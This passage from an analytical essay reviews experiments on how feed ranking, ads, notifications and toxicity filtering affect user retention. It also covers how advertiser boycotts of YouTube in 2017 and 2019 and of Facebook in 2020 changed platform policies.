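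The company extended the policy to all users by July 2022 and tightened it in April 2023. In August 2023 it also blocked news in Canada. Talaga and colleagues measured the effect using 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. The average news post drew about 2,400 reactions between April 2020 and March 2021, and about 520 between June 2023 and April 2024, a fall of 78%. The organisations posted as often as before. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League, rose over the same period, so the fall was not just part of a general decline in reactions on Facebook.

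Zaman and colleagues, by contrast, found that the 2021 policy reduced the number of political posts by only about half a percent and left their share unchanged. The two results are compatible because Zaman and colleagues counted the posts that pages published, while Talaga and colleagues counted the responses those posts received. News organisations kept publishing, but far fewer people saw their posts.

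The policy reduced the visibility of poor sources along with good ones. Low-quality outlets had drawn the most reactions around elections, and under the policy their reactions fell to about the same level as those of other outlets. So Facebook could reduce the reach of such material when it decided to, and advertising kept growing after a weak 2022. The method was crude, though, because it treated a careful report on a local election and an invented scandal alike as political content.

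On January 7, 2025, after Trump's election victory, Meta announced that it would stop demoting political content. Average reactions to news posts nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193, in the weeks around the announcement, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. Talaga and colleagues' data end in mid-February 2025, so the researchers can't tell how much of the rise came from the policy and how much from the eventful start of Trump's second term.

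Nobody has shown that either decision was a response to lost revenue, and Meta's advertising revenue kept growing quickly after political posts returned. The stated purpose of MSI was to promote friends' posts, but these did not regain prominence when political posts did. At the time of Boasberg's ruling in November 2025, fewer than 15% of the posts in Facebook's feed were original posts from friends.

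## Experiments on how users respond to feeds, notifications and advertising

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's surveys found that people were unhappy with their feeds, while its tests showed daily use rising. But the argument that markets correct bad objectives depends on people using a product less when it gets worse. Randomised experiments test this better than company histories can. They show that people do cut back when some things get worse, though usually slowly and by a few percent. Other changes make a feed more hostile but keep people on it for longer.

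### Losses that take months to appear

Google's search advertising team studied "ads blindness", the tendency of people who have seen poor ads to stop looking at ads at all. This is hard to measure because a group shown more ads immediately has more to click on, and the extra clicks hide any change in people's habits.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways around the problem. The first is to run the test for months and then show both groups identical pages. Any remaining difference must come from what people learned earlier. The second lets Google measure the learning as it happens. Each day, Google gives the new version to a fresh random sample of people and compares them with people who have had it for weeks. Both groups see the same thing that day, so only their past experience differs.

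Most of these studies lasted about three months. They found people became less willing to click after seeing poor ads and more willing after seeing good ones. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes this to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, a change its researchers say was good for both users and the business.

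This is a clear example of a company finding a long-run loss and correcting it for commercial reasons. However, the evidence comes from Google's own staff, who put no figure on the financial gain, and the studies followed browser cookies rather than people. The loss didn't depend on users leaving. Advertisers usually pay Google when someone clicks, so a user who kept searching but ignored the ads cost it money.

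Pandora, an American internet radio service, tested how people respond to ads when they can only listen less or pay to avoid them. From June 2014 to April 2016, it randomly assigned listeners to nine combinations of how often ads interrupted the music and how many played each time, keeping each listener in the same group for 21 months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 35 million listeners, including about 18 million in a control group with the usual number of ads.

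Each additional ad per hour on Pandora reduced listening in the experiment's final month by about 2.1%. About 18% of that fall came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or not at all that month. Some people also bought the ad-free subscription.

The effect took more than a year to develop fully. In the first month, a 10% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.2%, but by the end of the experiment the same increase reduced it by about 0.7%. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening also took over a year to settle. A company that ran either test for only a month would have missed most of the loss.

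But even the full loss of listening was small compared with the extra advertising. The group with the most ads heard 38% more of them per hour than the control group and listened for 2.9% fewer hours in the final month, so each person heard about 34% more ads (1.38 × 0.971 ≈ 1.34). If advertisers had paid the same price for each ad, Pandora would have earned far more from the extra ads than it lost by driving some listeners away. That assumption is doubtful, because Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser for the slots it already had. The experiment also changed ads only in the mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening, so the true response to a change everywhere was probably somewhat larger.

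Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate the effects from ordinary variation in how many ads people heard, ignoring the random assignment. These methods wrongly suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, when the experiment showed that they increased them. A company that relies on its own records may therefore notice a loss but blame the wrong cause, and the next step in the market argument would then fail.

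Facebook's experience with notifications gives that argument more support. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog's repost of an article by the company's analysts, describes a test in which some people received only a few notifications. The analysts suspected that happier users would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the test running for a year. Use slowly recovered, and by the end this group was using Facebook more than the comparison group. The quoted passage gives no sample size or percentages, so the gain may have been tiny.

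Instagram later cut notifications without having to wait a year for use to recover. Its older system favoured notifications that people were likely to click, even if they would probably have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) reported that a new model, which estimates how much difference a notification makes, allowed it to send substantially fewer with no decline in engagement. In both cases, once the company used the right measure, it could make its product less annoying without hurting its business.

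### What poor-quality content costs a platform

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that platforms typically decide whether to launch a ranking change after testing it for one or two weeks. Teams may also have goals that they measure against a holdout over six to twelve months. The review came out of a workshop with 18 participants from universities, a research institute and seven large platforms.

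The participants generally believed that giving weight to the quality of posts keeps more people coming back. Quality here means a score that is the same for every viewer, such as a rating for clickbait or spam. In the strongest public example, Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. The biggest changes came from no longer demoting clickbait and "ad farms", which are websites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

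YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos followed the same pattern over a shorter time. Goodrow describes the eventual gain in watch time but not the early loss, which Cunningham and colleagues report from Doerr's book. Three weeks after the change, watch time was down 0.5%, and it took about three months to recover and overtake the holdout group. If YouTube had decided at three weeks based on watch time alone, it would have kept recommending the tabloid videos.

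These two results support the idea that people eventually turn away from content that wastes their time, but they don't show how far to trust it in general. The Facebook figures come from leaked documents and a journalist's book, and the workshop's wider conclusion rests partly on unpublished experiments that outsiders can't check. Platforms also have reasons besides retention to care about quality, including advertisers, regulators and app stores. Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence that ranking by users' survey answers improves retention, although several platforms said privately that at least one of their survey models predicted retention.

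The review's conclusion that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform is more certain than its conclusions about any particular alternative. Several companies have kept random groups of users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to return. A group that Twitter had kept off its ranked timeline since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

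### Feeds that hold people's attention with hostility

The best-known outside test of a chronological feed took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to assign consenting Facebook and Instagram users, more than 20,000 on each platform, to either a chronological feed or their usual one for three months. According to the summary by Cunningham and colleagues, the chronological feed reduced average time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, which suggests that people use a platform less when its feed suits them less.

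But time spent doesn't show which feed was better for them. The chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because Meta's normal ranking demotes some of that material. The chronological feed had no significant effect on how hostile people felt towards the other party. The study changed only the participants' feeds, so their friends and the publishers they followed were still writing posts for an audience whose feeds Meta ranked.

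*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study that asked 806 American Twitter users about individual tweets to find out whether they liked what the ranked feed showed them. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of the tweets without being told which list each came from.

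The tweets in Twitter's ranked timeline were angrier than those in the chronological one by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents by 0.24. When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they were shown, people rated the political tweets in the ranked timeline 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological one. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend longer on the site.

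This is good evidence that engagement was a poor guide to what people wanted from political tweets. Across all topics, however, people slightly preferred the ranked timeline's tweets, so the study doesn't show that the timeline was worse overall. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The study covered only a few days of use, so it can't show whether disliked tweets eventually drove people away.

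Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the tweets people said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A company that ranked posts by stated preferences instead of engagement would not necessarily reduce the harm critics worry about.

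*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether hostility holds attention by removing it from people's feeds. The study recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter, to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from the treatment group if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten people would call them toxic. This removed about 7% of what the group would have seen and made the rest of their feed 73% less toxic, on average, than the control group's.

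People with the cleaner feeds used them less. A combined measure of time, clicks, posts and ad views fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, they spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer ads. To earn the same amount from these users, Facebook would have needed to charge about 37% more per ad (1/0.73 ≈ 1.37).

The people with cleaner feeds also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, especially other social media such as Reddit. Some people therefore went elsewhere when their community became more pleasant, whereas Zuckerberg's defence of the market assumed that people would leave an unpleasant community for another one.

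The sample was small and made up of heavy desktop users, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. Any disturbance to a finely tuned feed might also reduce use, but a second experiment, with 4,120 people recruited online, gives some reason to doubt that this explains the whole result. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. They didn't want more money to read merely profane posts, which they tended to find more entertaining. So curiosity can keep people reading posts they would rather not have seen, but people also enjoy some posts that a toxicity classifier would remove.

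### Is a cleaner feed always a better one?

A newer experiment makes it harder to treat a toxic feed simply as a worse product. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study that hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and asked 664 desktop users about anxiety and depression. Among people whose feeds hid toxic posts, symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.34. Randomly hiding a similar number of other posts had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't come from the removal of posts in itself.

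The paper's explanation is that hostile posts often come from people the user knows, so removing them also removes news of what those people care about. The increase in symptoms was larger for users whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and almost absent for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around subjects rather than friends. The result is surprising, comes from a single small sample, and needs repeating. It also doesn't mean that social media is good for mental health overall. The same paper cites two experiments in which people who deactivated Facebook before a US election felt slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations in 2018 and about 0.06 in 2020. Still, defenders of engagement can fairly reply that some people who keep reading a quarrelsome feed may be getting company from it.

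Hiding hostile posts doesn't always reduce engagement. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a network where people talk to their neighbours under their real names. The first, in 2022, hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them, so it reduced views of those comments by 12%. The second, which began in November 2023, scored posts as soon as people wrote them and reduced views of offensive ones by 95%. Neither trial found a significant effect on visits, reading or posting, though both were large enough to detect effects less than half the size of the one in the browser-extension experiment.

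The most likely reason for the difference is that Nextdoor had much less content to hide. In the first trial, people in the control group saw about 360 comments over 30 days, and only two or three of those had been reported as hurtful or harmful. The second trial also used a much stricter test of toxicity than the browser extension, which hid about one item in fourteen. A platform can therefore remove its most offensive posts without losing users, but it won't gain any either. Based on Nextdoor's results, a company that cares only about retention would have no reason to pay for the filter.

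Researchers have recently tested changes to ranking that are gentler than outright hiding. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative algorithms with the platforms' own ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X. The study included 9,386 people and ran for six months around the 2024 US election. One algorithm ranked compassionate and thoughtful posts higher and insults lower. Another added articles from reliable news organisations. A third was designed to find political posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value.

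Taken together, the five algorithms reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. So X was probably not getting as much time as it could from its users, and a less divisive feed need not have reduced the time they spent there.

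People with the altered feeds nevertheless reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The algorithm that added news and another that challenged political stereotypes were mainly responsible. The researchers suspect that news can be upsetting and that the additions displaced posts people valued. Overall, the altered feeds were a little better for politics, a little worse for the people reading them, and roughly neutral for business. The trial covered only desktop use, and 7,709 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension didn't meet the conditions for the final sample, although the researchers found no sign that those who stopped differed between groups.

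Stray and colleagues compare their result with a shorter experiment by Piccardi and colleagues (2025), which ranked hostile political posts lower on X for ten days and narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points. A third experiment on X assigned active users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes the chronological feed's effect on engagement as mild and not statistically significant. By contrast, a chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by 20% in 2020. The effect seems to depend heavily on the platform, and perhaps on the month. In the paper's own simulations of X, the chronological feed increased retweets in about a third of cases.

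### Why people stay when the product gets worse

Some annoyances don't bother people enough to matter. Since 2013, Facebook has withheld ads from a small random group of users, which it uses to measure the combined effect of its other experiments. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* uses this group to study how ads affect people over many years. Collis and his colleagues offered users with and without ads money to deactivate their accounts, and compared how much each group wanted.

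According to the *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, the amount Facebook was worth to users did not differ significantly between those who saw ads and those who didn't. The sample of about 53,000 people was large enough to rule out a difference of more than roughly a tenth of what Facebook was worth to a typical user. The researchers could recruit only people who still used Facebook, so the comparison leaves out anyone the ads had already driven away. Some of the researchers worked for Meta.

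The ads did affect how long people stayed. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the nine-year experiment that implies a 10% increase in ads would cut time on Facebook by about 0.9%, close to Pandora's long-run figure of 0.7%. The paper's own experiment, with 1,810 American Facebook users, also found a small effect. When a browser extension hid 82% of the ads that people would have seen, their time on Facebook rose by only 6% over six weeks. The effect was still small after nineteen weeks, and there was little sign of people moving to or from other platforms. More than a fifth of participants could have dropped out by week six and nearly half by the end, but at similar rates in every group.

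At that level of sensitivity, showing 10% more ads would still give Facebook about 9% more ad views after some people cut back. User departures alone would not stop it from adding ads until the ads became much more intrusive or advertisers began to pay less. As at Google, poor ads did more damage than numerous ones. When the extension replaced people's personalised ads with ads meant for others, they clicked less, and in the long run their time on Facebook fell by 13%.

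Habit is a second reason. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 Americans with Android phones in spring 2020. They paid some participants to use social media less and gave some an app for limiting their own future use. Paying $2.50 for each hour avoided cut use by 56 minutes a day. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues use this result as a benchmark for the 1.3-minute effect in their toxicity experiment.

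After the payments ended, people continued to use social media less than the comparison group, which suggests that their earlier use had been partly a self-reinforcing habit. People who were given an app for limiting their phone use voluntarily set limits and used their phones less as a result. Their choice suggests that they had been spending more time on their phones than they wanted.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The figure depends on their economic model, and they collected the data early in the pandemic, when people had unusually few other things to do. But if it is even roughly right, the harm appears as a large gain in a company's usage figures, and helping people behave as they wish would reduce use by nearly a third. Someone with a strong habit may never reach the point at which Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts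 she would quit.

The third reason is that other people use the platforms. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American university students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. By the usual reasoning, they valued both apps a good deal.

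The researchers then asked students about deactivating their accounts if others at the university did the same. The average student would pay $28 for everyone to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. This is consistent with their earlier answers. A student may dislike TikTok but expect to miss jokes and party invitations if she alone gave it up. She would rather use it than be the only person without it, but she would most prefer that nobody on campus had it. The researchers call this a collective trap, because each person who stays makes leaving worse for the others.

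Students may have misjudged a situation they had never lived through, and people who have graduated may depend less on any single group of friends. Four weeks without an app is also different from a world without it. Even so, the experiment shows why an individual's decision to stay on a platform is weak evidence that it makes people better off. Even a perfectly run A/B test would not reveal the trap. If TikTok took a feature that everyone disliked away from one randomly chosen student, she would keep using the app with or without the feature because her friends would still be on it.

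Finally, a company may have so little competition that quality hardly affects its revenue. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He cited a 2020 study in which Google examined what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. Mehta treated this as a sign of monopoly power, since a company with strong rivals would expect to lose customers.

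Search isn't a social feed, and Google also paid to be the default search engine on many phones and browsers, so users of competing apps may be less forgiving. The comparison with Google's work on ads blindness is still useful. Through careful measurement in both cases, Google found that poor ads cost it money, and removed many of them, but found that poorer search results would not cost it money.

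### Which harms retention can reveal

Retention data best reveal a harm when users can feel it, dislike it and can avoid it by opening the app less. Clickbait, ad farms and constant notifications fit this description because they waste the user's own time, and each user can leave without needing others to leave too. Even then, to detect the harm, the company needs a holdout that lasts for months and must measure how often people return as well as how long they stay. Too many ads also drive people away, but at the rates in these experiments the company usually gains more from the ads than it loses.

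Retention is a poor guide to lasting effects on well-being, and to anger, regret and compulsive use, because those three can bring people back. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with the old one, and found no difference in general well-being after six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

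Those small averages could mean that ranking does little harm, or they could hide serious harm to a few people. If a change makes one user in ten noticeably worse off and doesn't affect the rest, the average will barely move, and retention won't fall unless those users quit. The workshop's participants disagreed about how common this is. Several platforms often saw large differences in effects between countries, age groups, and frequent and occasional users, while others thought that most changes affected everyone similarly.

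Harm to other people is the hardest to detect, even when it passes through the platform's own users. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who saw fewer toxic posts because of a filter also wrote fewer toxic posts themselves, by about 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This benefited their readers, but most of those readers were outside the experiment, so any extra visits they made would not be counted as a benefit of the filter. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which reports an experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India, finds that a change to people's feeds reduced their sharing of toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind. A platform would record that drop in use as a failure, which can make the decision to reduce harm difficult.

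## Advertisers leave YouTube in 2017 and Facebook in 2020

Users tend to punish a platform slowly, and mostly for wasting their time. Advertisers can pause a campaign in an afternoon, and in principle they could also punish a platform for harms that never drive users away. Hundreds of companies stopped buying ads on YouTube in 2017, and more than a thousand stopped buying them on Facebook in 2020. Both platforms responded mostly by changing where ads could appear and what people could post, rather than what their recommenders were designed to increase.

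### What an advertiser is complaining about

In *From brand safety to suitability*, Griffin (2023) describes four ways advertisers' demand for brand safety affects what people see. A platform can ban content that might damage a brand, demonetise it by removing only its ads, offer settings that let each advertiser avoid it, or recommend it less.

Only the last of these involves the recommender. The size of a video's audience greatly affects the harm it does but has little effect on the advertiser's problem. Suppose a video praising a terrorist group gets a million views, 700,000 of them through recommendations, and an airline's ad plays before it. Once YouTube removes the ad, the airline has little left to complain about, even if the recommender brings the video another million viewers. If YouTube instead stops recommending the video but leaves the ad in place, far fewer people see the video,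 but a reporter can still embarrass the airline with a single screenshot.

Advertisers also know little about where their ads run, because software places them automatically. In March 2017, Google was still only promising to give all its advertisers reports on which videos had carried their ads. According to MarTech's *Timeline*, advertisers had long asked Google and Facebook for outside audits and more openness. Hill's *Stop hate for profit* (2025) describes widespread unease in the industry about letting platforms assess themselves, since most advertisers couldn't check the figures independently.

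Advertisers usually learn about a problem from a journalist or a campaigner. Their reaction therefore depends on publicity, and harm can grow for years without any of them noticing.

### The withdrawals of March 2017

An investigation by The Times of London found well-known brands' ads on YouTube videos from terrorist organisations. British companies and the UK government withdrew their advertising, and Parliament summoned Google to explain itself. By late March 2017, the withdrawals had spread to American companies including PepsiCo, McDonald's and Johnson & Johnson, as Ingram (2017) reported in *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million*. The Independent put the number of companies at more than 250.

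The complaint was unusually strong because YouTube shares advertising revenue with video creators. A brand whose ad ran on an extremist's video could also be helping to pay him.

The $750 million in Ingram's headline came from the stockbroker Nomura Instinet. Five of the 20 largest US advertisers had left YouTube, and together they accounted for 7.5% of the US advertising market. Nomura expected YouTube to take in $10.2 billion that year, and 7.5% of that is about $765 million. The estimate assumes that the five companies bought the same share of YouTube's ads as of all US advertising, that they would stay away all year, and that nobody else would buy the space, but it leaves out the other companies that left.

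Even $750 million was only about 1% of the nearly $73 billion that Nomura expected Google to earn from advertising in 2017, according to Business Insider's *YouTube's advertiser boycott probably won't dent Google's empire*. The companies had also reportedly kept buying ads on Google's search pages. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets expected the effect to be minimal. Google's parent company did not report YouTube's revenue separately at the time, so outsiders can't tell which forecast was closer.

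Many advertisers soon returned. By early April, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, was saying that "many advertisers never left and many have decided to come back", according to MediaNews4U's *Google to provide third party brand safety reporting on YouTube* (2017). But Procter & Gamble stayed away for about a year, and Hill notes that some observers credited the company with an important part in the changes that followed.

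### What YouTube changed

Google responded within days. On March 21, Schindler (2017), in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*, apologised to the brands and announced several measures:

- Google would remove ads more effectively from content that attacked people over their race, religion or gender.
- New default settings would keep ads off "potentially objectionable" content unless a brand chose otherwise.
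- Advertisers would be able to exclude particular sites and channels from all their campaigns at once.
- Google would hire more reviewers and build new software to check content for advertising.

Schindler added that YouTube was reconsidering what it allowed on the site, as well as what could carry ads, but he did not mention recommendations.

YouTube later sorted its videos into three tiers, for advertisers with a high, medium or low tolerance for risk. The middle tier is the default for most advertisers. Software now checks every video eligible for ads, sometimes crudely. Griffin quotes a YouTube policy under which videos discussing terrorism, war or death are never safe for advertising, so a careful report on a war can lose its ads just as a video celebrating the war can. She also cites an independent investigation that found that words such as "gay" triggered demonetisation, while otherwise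 identical videos without those words kept their ads. Madio and Quinn predict this kind of excessive moderation.

YouTube also restricted its partner programme, which lets creators share in advertising revenue and had been open to almost anyone since 2012. In early 2017, YouTube began to require channels to have 10,000 lifetime views. In February 2018, it raised the requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous twelve months, and removed existing partners who fell short.

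The second change was much more severe. Since a view lasted at least 30 seconds, a channel could have met the old requirement with 83 hours of viewing over its lifetime. The new one required about 48 times as much in a single year. It also gave small creators another reason to try to increase watch time.

YouTube said that 99% of the creators it removed from the programme had been earning less than $100 a year from it. Most had done nothing wrong. With fewer channels carrying ads, YouTube could have people check more of them. This protected advertisers, but the excluded channels could still post and the recommender could still promote them.

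### What happened to creators

Creators called the episode the "Adpocalypse". In May 2017, Tubefilter reported that David Pakman, a progressive news host, had at one point lost 99% of his advertising income and had since regained about a third of the loss. Other creators put more effort into the streaming service Twitch or asked their fans for monthly subscriptions on Patreon.

Rasskazova (2026), in *Content demonetisation and creators' participation*, compares creators affected by the 2017 boycott with others, before and after it began. Affected creators cut their weekly uploads by 10%, with declines ranging from 1% to 12% depending on audience size. About 3.3% of the creators in the sample became inactive between March and October, though some would presumably have stopped anyway.

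The 2018 threshold allows a cleaner test, because a channel with 990 subscribers is probably much like one with 1,010 except that it lost its place in the programme. In *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*, Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023) use this comparison to study 484 German channels with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers, excluding those closest to the threshold in case they had manipulated their subscriber counts. Over the next six months, channels that lost partner status uploaded 2.8 fewer videos a month than they would otherwise have done, a very large drop given that the average channel in the sample uploaded 3.2.

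The share of likes among all likes and dislikes on their videos also fell, by 4.8 percentage points, although the evidence for this is weaker. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues also conclude that the channels covered a narrower range of subjects, because the number of distinct keywords the channels used fell by about 25 a month. But a channel that posts fewer videos will probably use fewer keywords even if it covers the same subjects.

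Most of these creators had been earning almost nothing, so money alone can hardly explain why they cut back so much. Uploads fell mainly among those who had been on YouTube longest, and the researchers suggest that losing partner status hurt them more than losing income. The study covers only small channels, and nearly half of those in its first round of data had left YouTube by the second, in 2020.

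Some YouTube creators shifted effort to Patreon. Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023), in *YouTube “Adpocalypse”*, followed more than 11,000 video creators on Patreon from August 2017 to August 2018 and compared those who also used YouTube with those who didn't. After YouTube announced in December 2017 that it would tighten its rules, the YouTube group posted more material for paying subscribers and gained more of them.

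The total toxicity of posts on Patreon, which software estimated from their titles, rose too. This was because there were more posts, not because the average post became more toxic. The researchers could study only creators whose pages still existed in 2022, and titles are a rough guide to what a video contains. Still, the result suggests that YouTube's rules moved some objectionable material to Patreon, where advertisers had no say.

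A creator who loses ads can still earn money from YouTube viewers in other ways. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022) compares matched channels and finds that those that adopted alternative sources of income later posted more than those that didn't. Channels that were already planning to grow may have done both, so this doesn't prove that the money caused the extra videos. But it gives some reason to doubt that demonetisation removes a popular channel's motive to post.

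Demonetisation can also change who advertises. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) finds that channels promoting conspiracy theories carried fewer ads than others, but that those ads were more often predatory. Reputable brands were better protected as a result, but viewers were arguably worse off, since they still saw the videos and were now more likely to encounter a scam.

### Did YouTube's ranking change?

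YouTube has denied that demonetising a video affects how often the site recommends it. Griffin finds no conclusive evidence either way, though she mentions a creator whose investigation found that demonetisation and recommendations were closely linked on his channel. She argues that YouTube wouldn't need to use demonetisation directly, because it could design the recommender to demote the kinds of video that tend to lose their ads, which would make business sense.

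*Conspiracy Brokers*, a study by outside researchers, suggests that YouTube may promote videos that it can sell ads on. Among ordinary videos that the researchers had visited at least ten times, those with ads averaged 12.9 million views and those without averaged 3.7 million. But the partner programme admits only channels that already have an audience, so popularity could just as easily explain the ads.

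Even if YouTube did favour videos with ads, it would be correcting for what advertisers dislike, which only partly overlaps with what harms people. YouTube's clearest change to how it recommends harmful material was to demote borderline videos. It did this about two years after the boycott, and advertisers' objections were only one of several reasons. The 2017 boycott may therefore have contributed to a change in ranking, but it changed ad placement much sooner.

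### Comments on children's videos in 2019

The February 2019 withdrawal is more revealing because the complaint behind it was partly about recommendations. On February 17, the YouTuber Matt Watson posted a video about people using the site to find sexualised material involving children. According to Euronews (2019), he showed that after someone watched videos of adult women, YouTube suggested videos of young girls doing gymnastics or licking popsicles. He also showed comments beneath such videos that marked the moments when the girls were in suggestive positions. The news site TechCrunch reproduced the suggestions.

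Disney, Nestlé and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, reportedly stopped advertising on YouTube within days. The story spread through a blogger's claim, according to *Disney, Epic Games Pull YouTube Ads After Blogger Makes 'Pedophilia Ring' Claim* (Bergen, De Vynck and Palmeri, 2019). The comments drew most of the attention. AT&T, which had also left in 2017, said it would stay away until YouTube could "protect our brand from offensive content of any kind". YouTube deleted accounts and disabled comments on tens of millions of videos, according to FOX 29's *Nestle, AT&T pull YouTube ads over pedophile concerns* (2019).

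Removing the comments protected brands and also took away a tool that people had been using to direct one another to particular moments in children's videos. The removal applied whether or not a video carried ads. But it did not address how those people were finding the videos.

YouTube addressed that question in June, after New York Times reporters asked about it. It said it would limit recommendations of videos that it thought put children at risk, but it refused to stop recommending videos of children altogether. Tubefilter reported that YouTube pointed out how much viewing depended on recommendations. Streaming Media's *YouTube Highlights Video Policies Meant to Protect Minors* reported that YouTube also argued that removing the recommendations would hurt creators who relied on the traffic.

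That argument has some merit, since most videos of children are harmless and a family that films its holidays doesn't deserve to lose its audience. But YouTube's reasons also show which fixes commercial pressure favours. Disabling comments probably reduced viewing only a little, whereas switching off recommendations would have reduced it a lot. YouTube partly limited recommendations after questions from journalists, and nothing suggests that the advertisers had made this a condition of returning.

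YouTube also said it had removed more than 800,000 videos for breaking its child safety rules in the first quarter of 2019, most of them before they had ten views. The removals were useful, but the recommender had barely begun to show most of those videos to anyone.

### Stop Hate for Profit

Campaigners started the Facebook boycott, whereas the YouTube one followed a newspaper's discovery of misplaced ads. In June 2020, the month after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, a coalition of American civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July. Its members included the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and Color of Change. They accused Facebook of amplifying hatred and disinformation, and objected to its lenient treatment of inflammatory posts by Donald Trump.

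The Stop Hate for Profit campaign asked for much more than safer places for ads. Hill describes nine demands about support for victims of harassment, enforcement against hate groups, and Facebook's accountability to the people harmed. More than 1,000 advertisers publicly joined, roughly one in 9,000 of Facebook's more than nine million, though they included some of its best-known customers.

Hsu and Lutz (2020), in *More than 1000 companies boycotted Facebook. Did it work?*, cite estimates from the analytics firm Pathmatics that the top 100 advertisers spent $221.4 million on Facebook between July 1 and July 29, 12% less than the top 100 had spent a year earlier. Nine of them had formally announced that they were cutting back, and their spending fell from $26.2 million to $507,500. If that comparison is also with the previous July, these nine companies account for about 85% of the decline.

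How much this mattered depended on the share of Facebook's revenue that came from its largest advertisers. Search Engine Land's *Did the Facebook Ads boycott actually work?* (2020) put the top 100's share at about 6%, based partly on Pathmatics' analysis. Facebook said it was 16% in the second quarter of 2020, which is probably more accurate because Facebook can see all of its own sales. That share implies that the top 100 were spending about $1 billion a month, several times what Pathmatics detected in July. Even at 16%, a 12% cut by the top 100 would have reduced Facebook's revenue by only about 2%.

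Some companies stayed away long after July. The figures below are Pathmatics' estimates of average monthly spending in 2020, from Abril (2020), *The Facebook ad boycott ended months ago*:

| Company | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $5.1 million | almost nothing |
| Netflix | $1.8 million | $286,000 |
| Target | $1.7 million | $419,000 |
| Clorox | $1.6 million | nothing |

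Microsoft had been Facebook's third-largest advertiser in 2019. Yet these four companies together cut their spending by only about $28 million over the quarter, or 0.13% of Facebook's revenue. Even if Pathmatics captured only a fifth of their actual spending, the loss would have been less than 1% of revenue.

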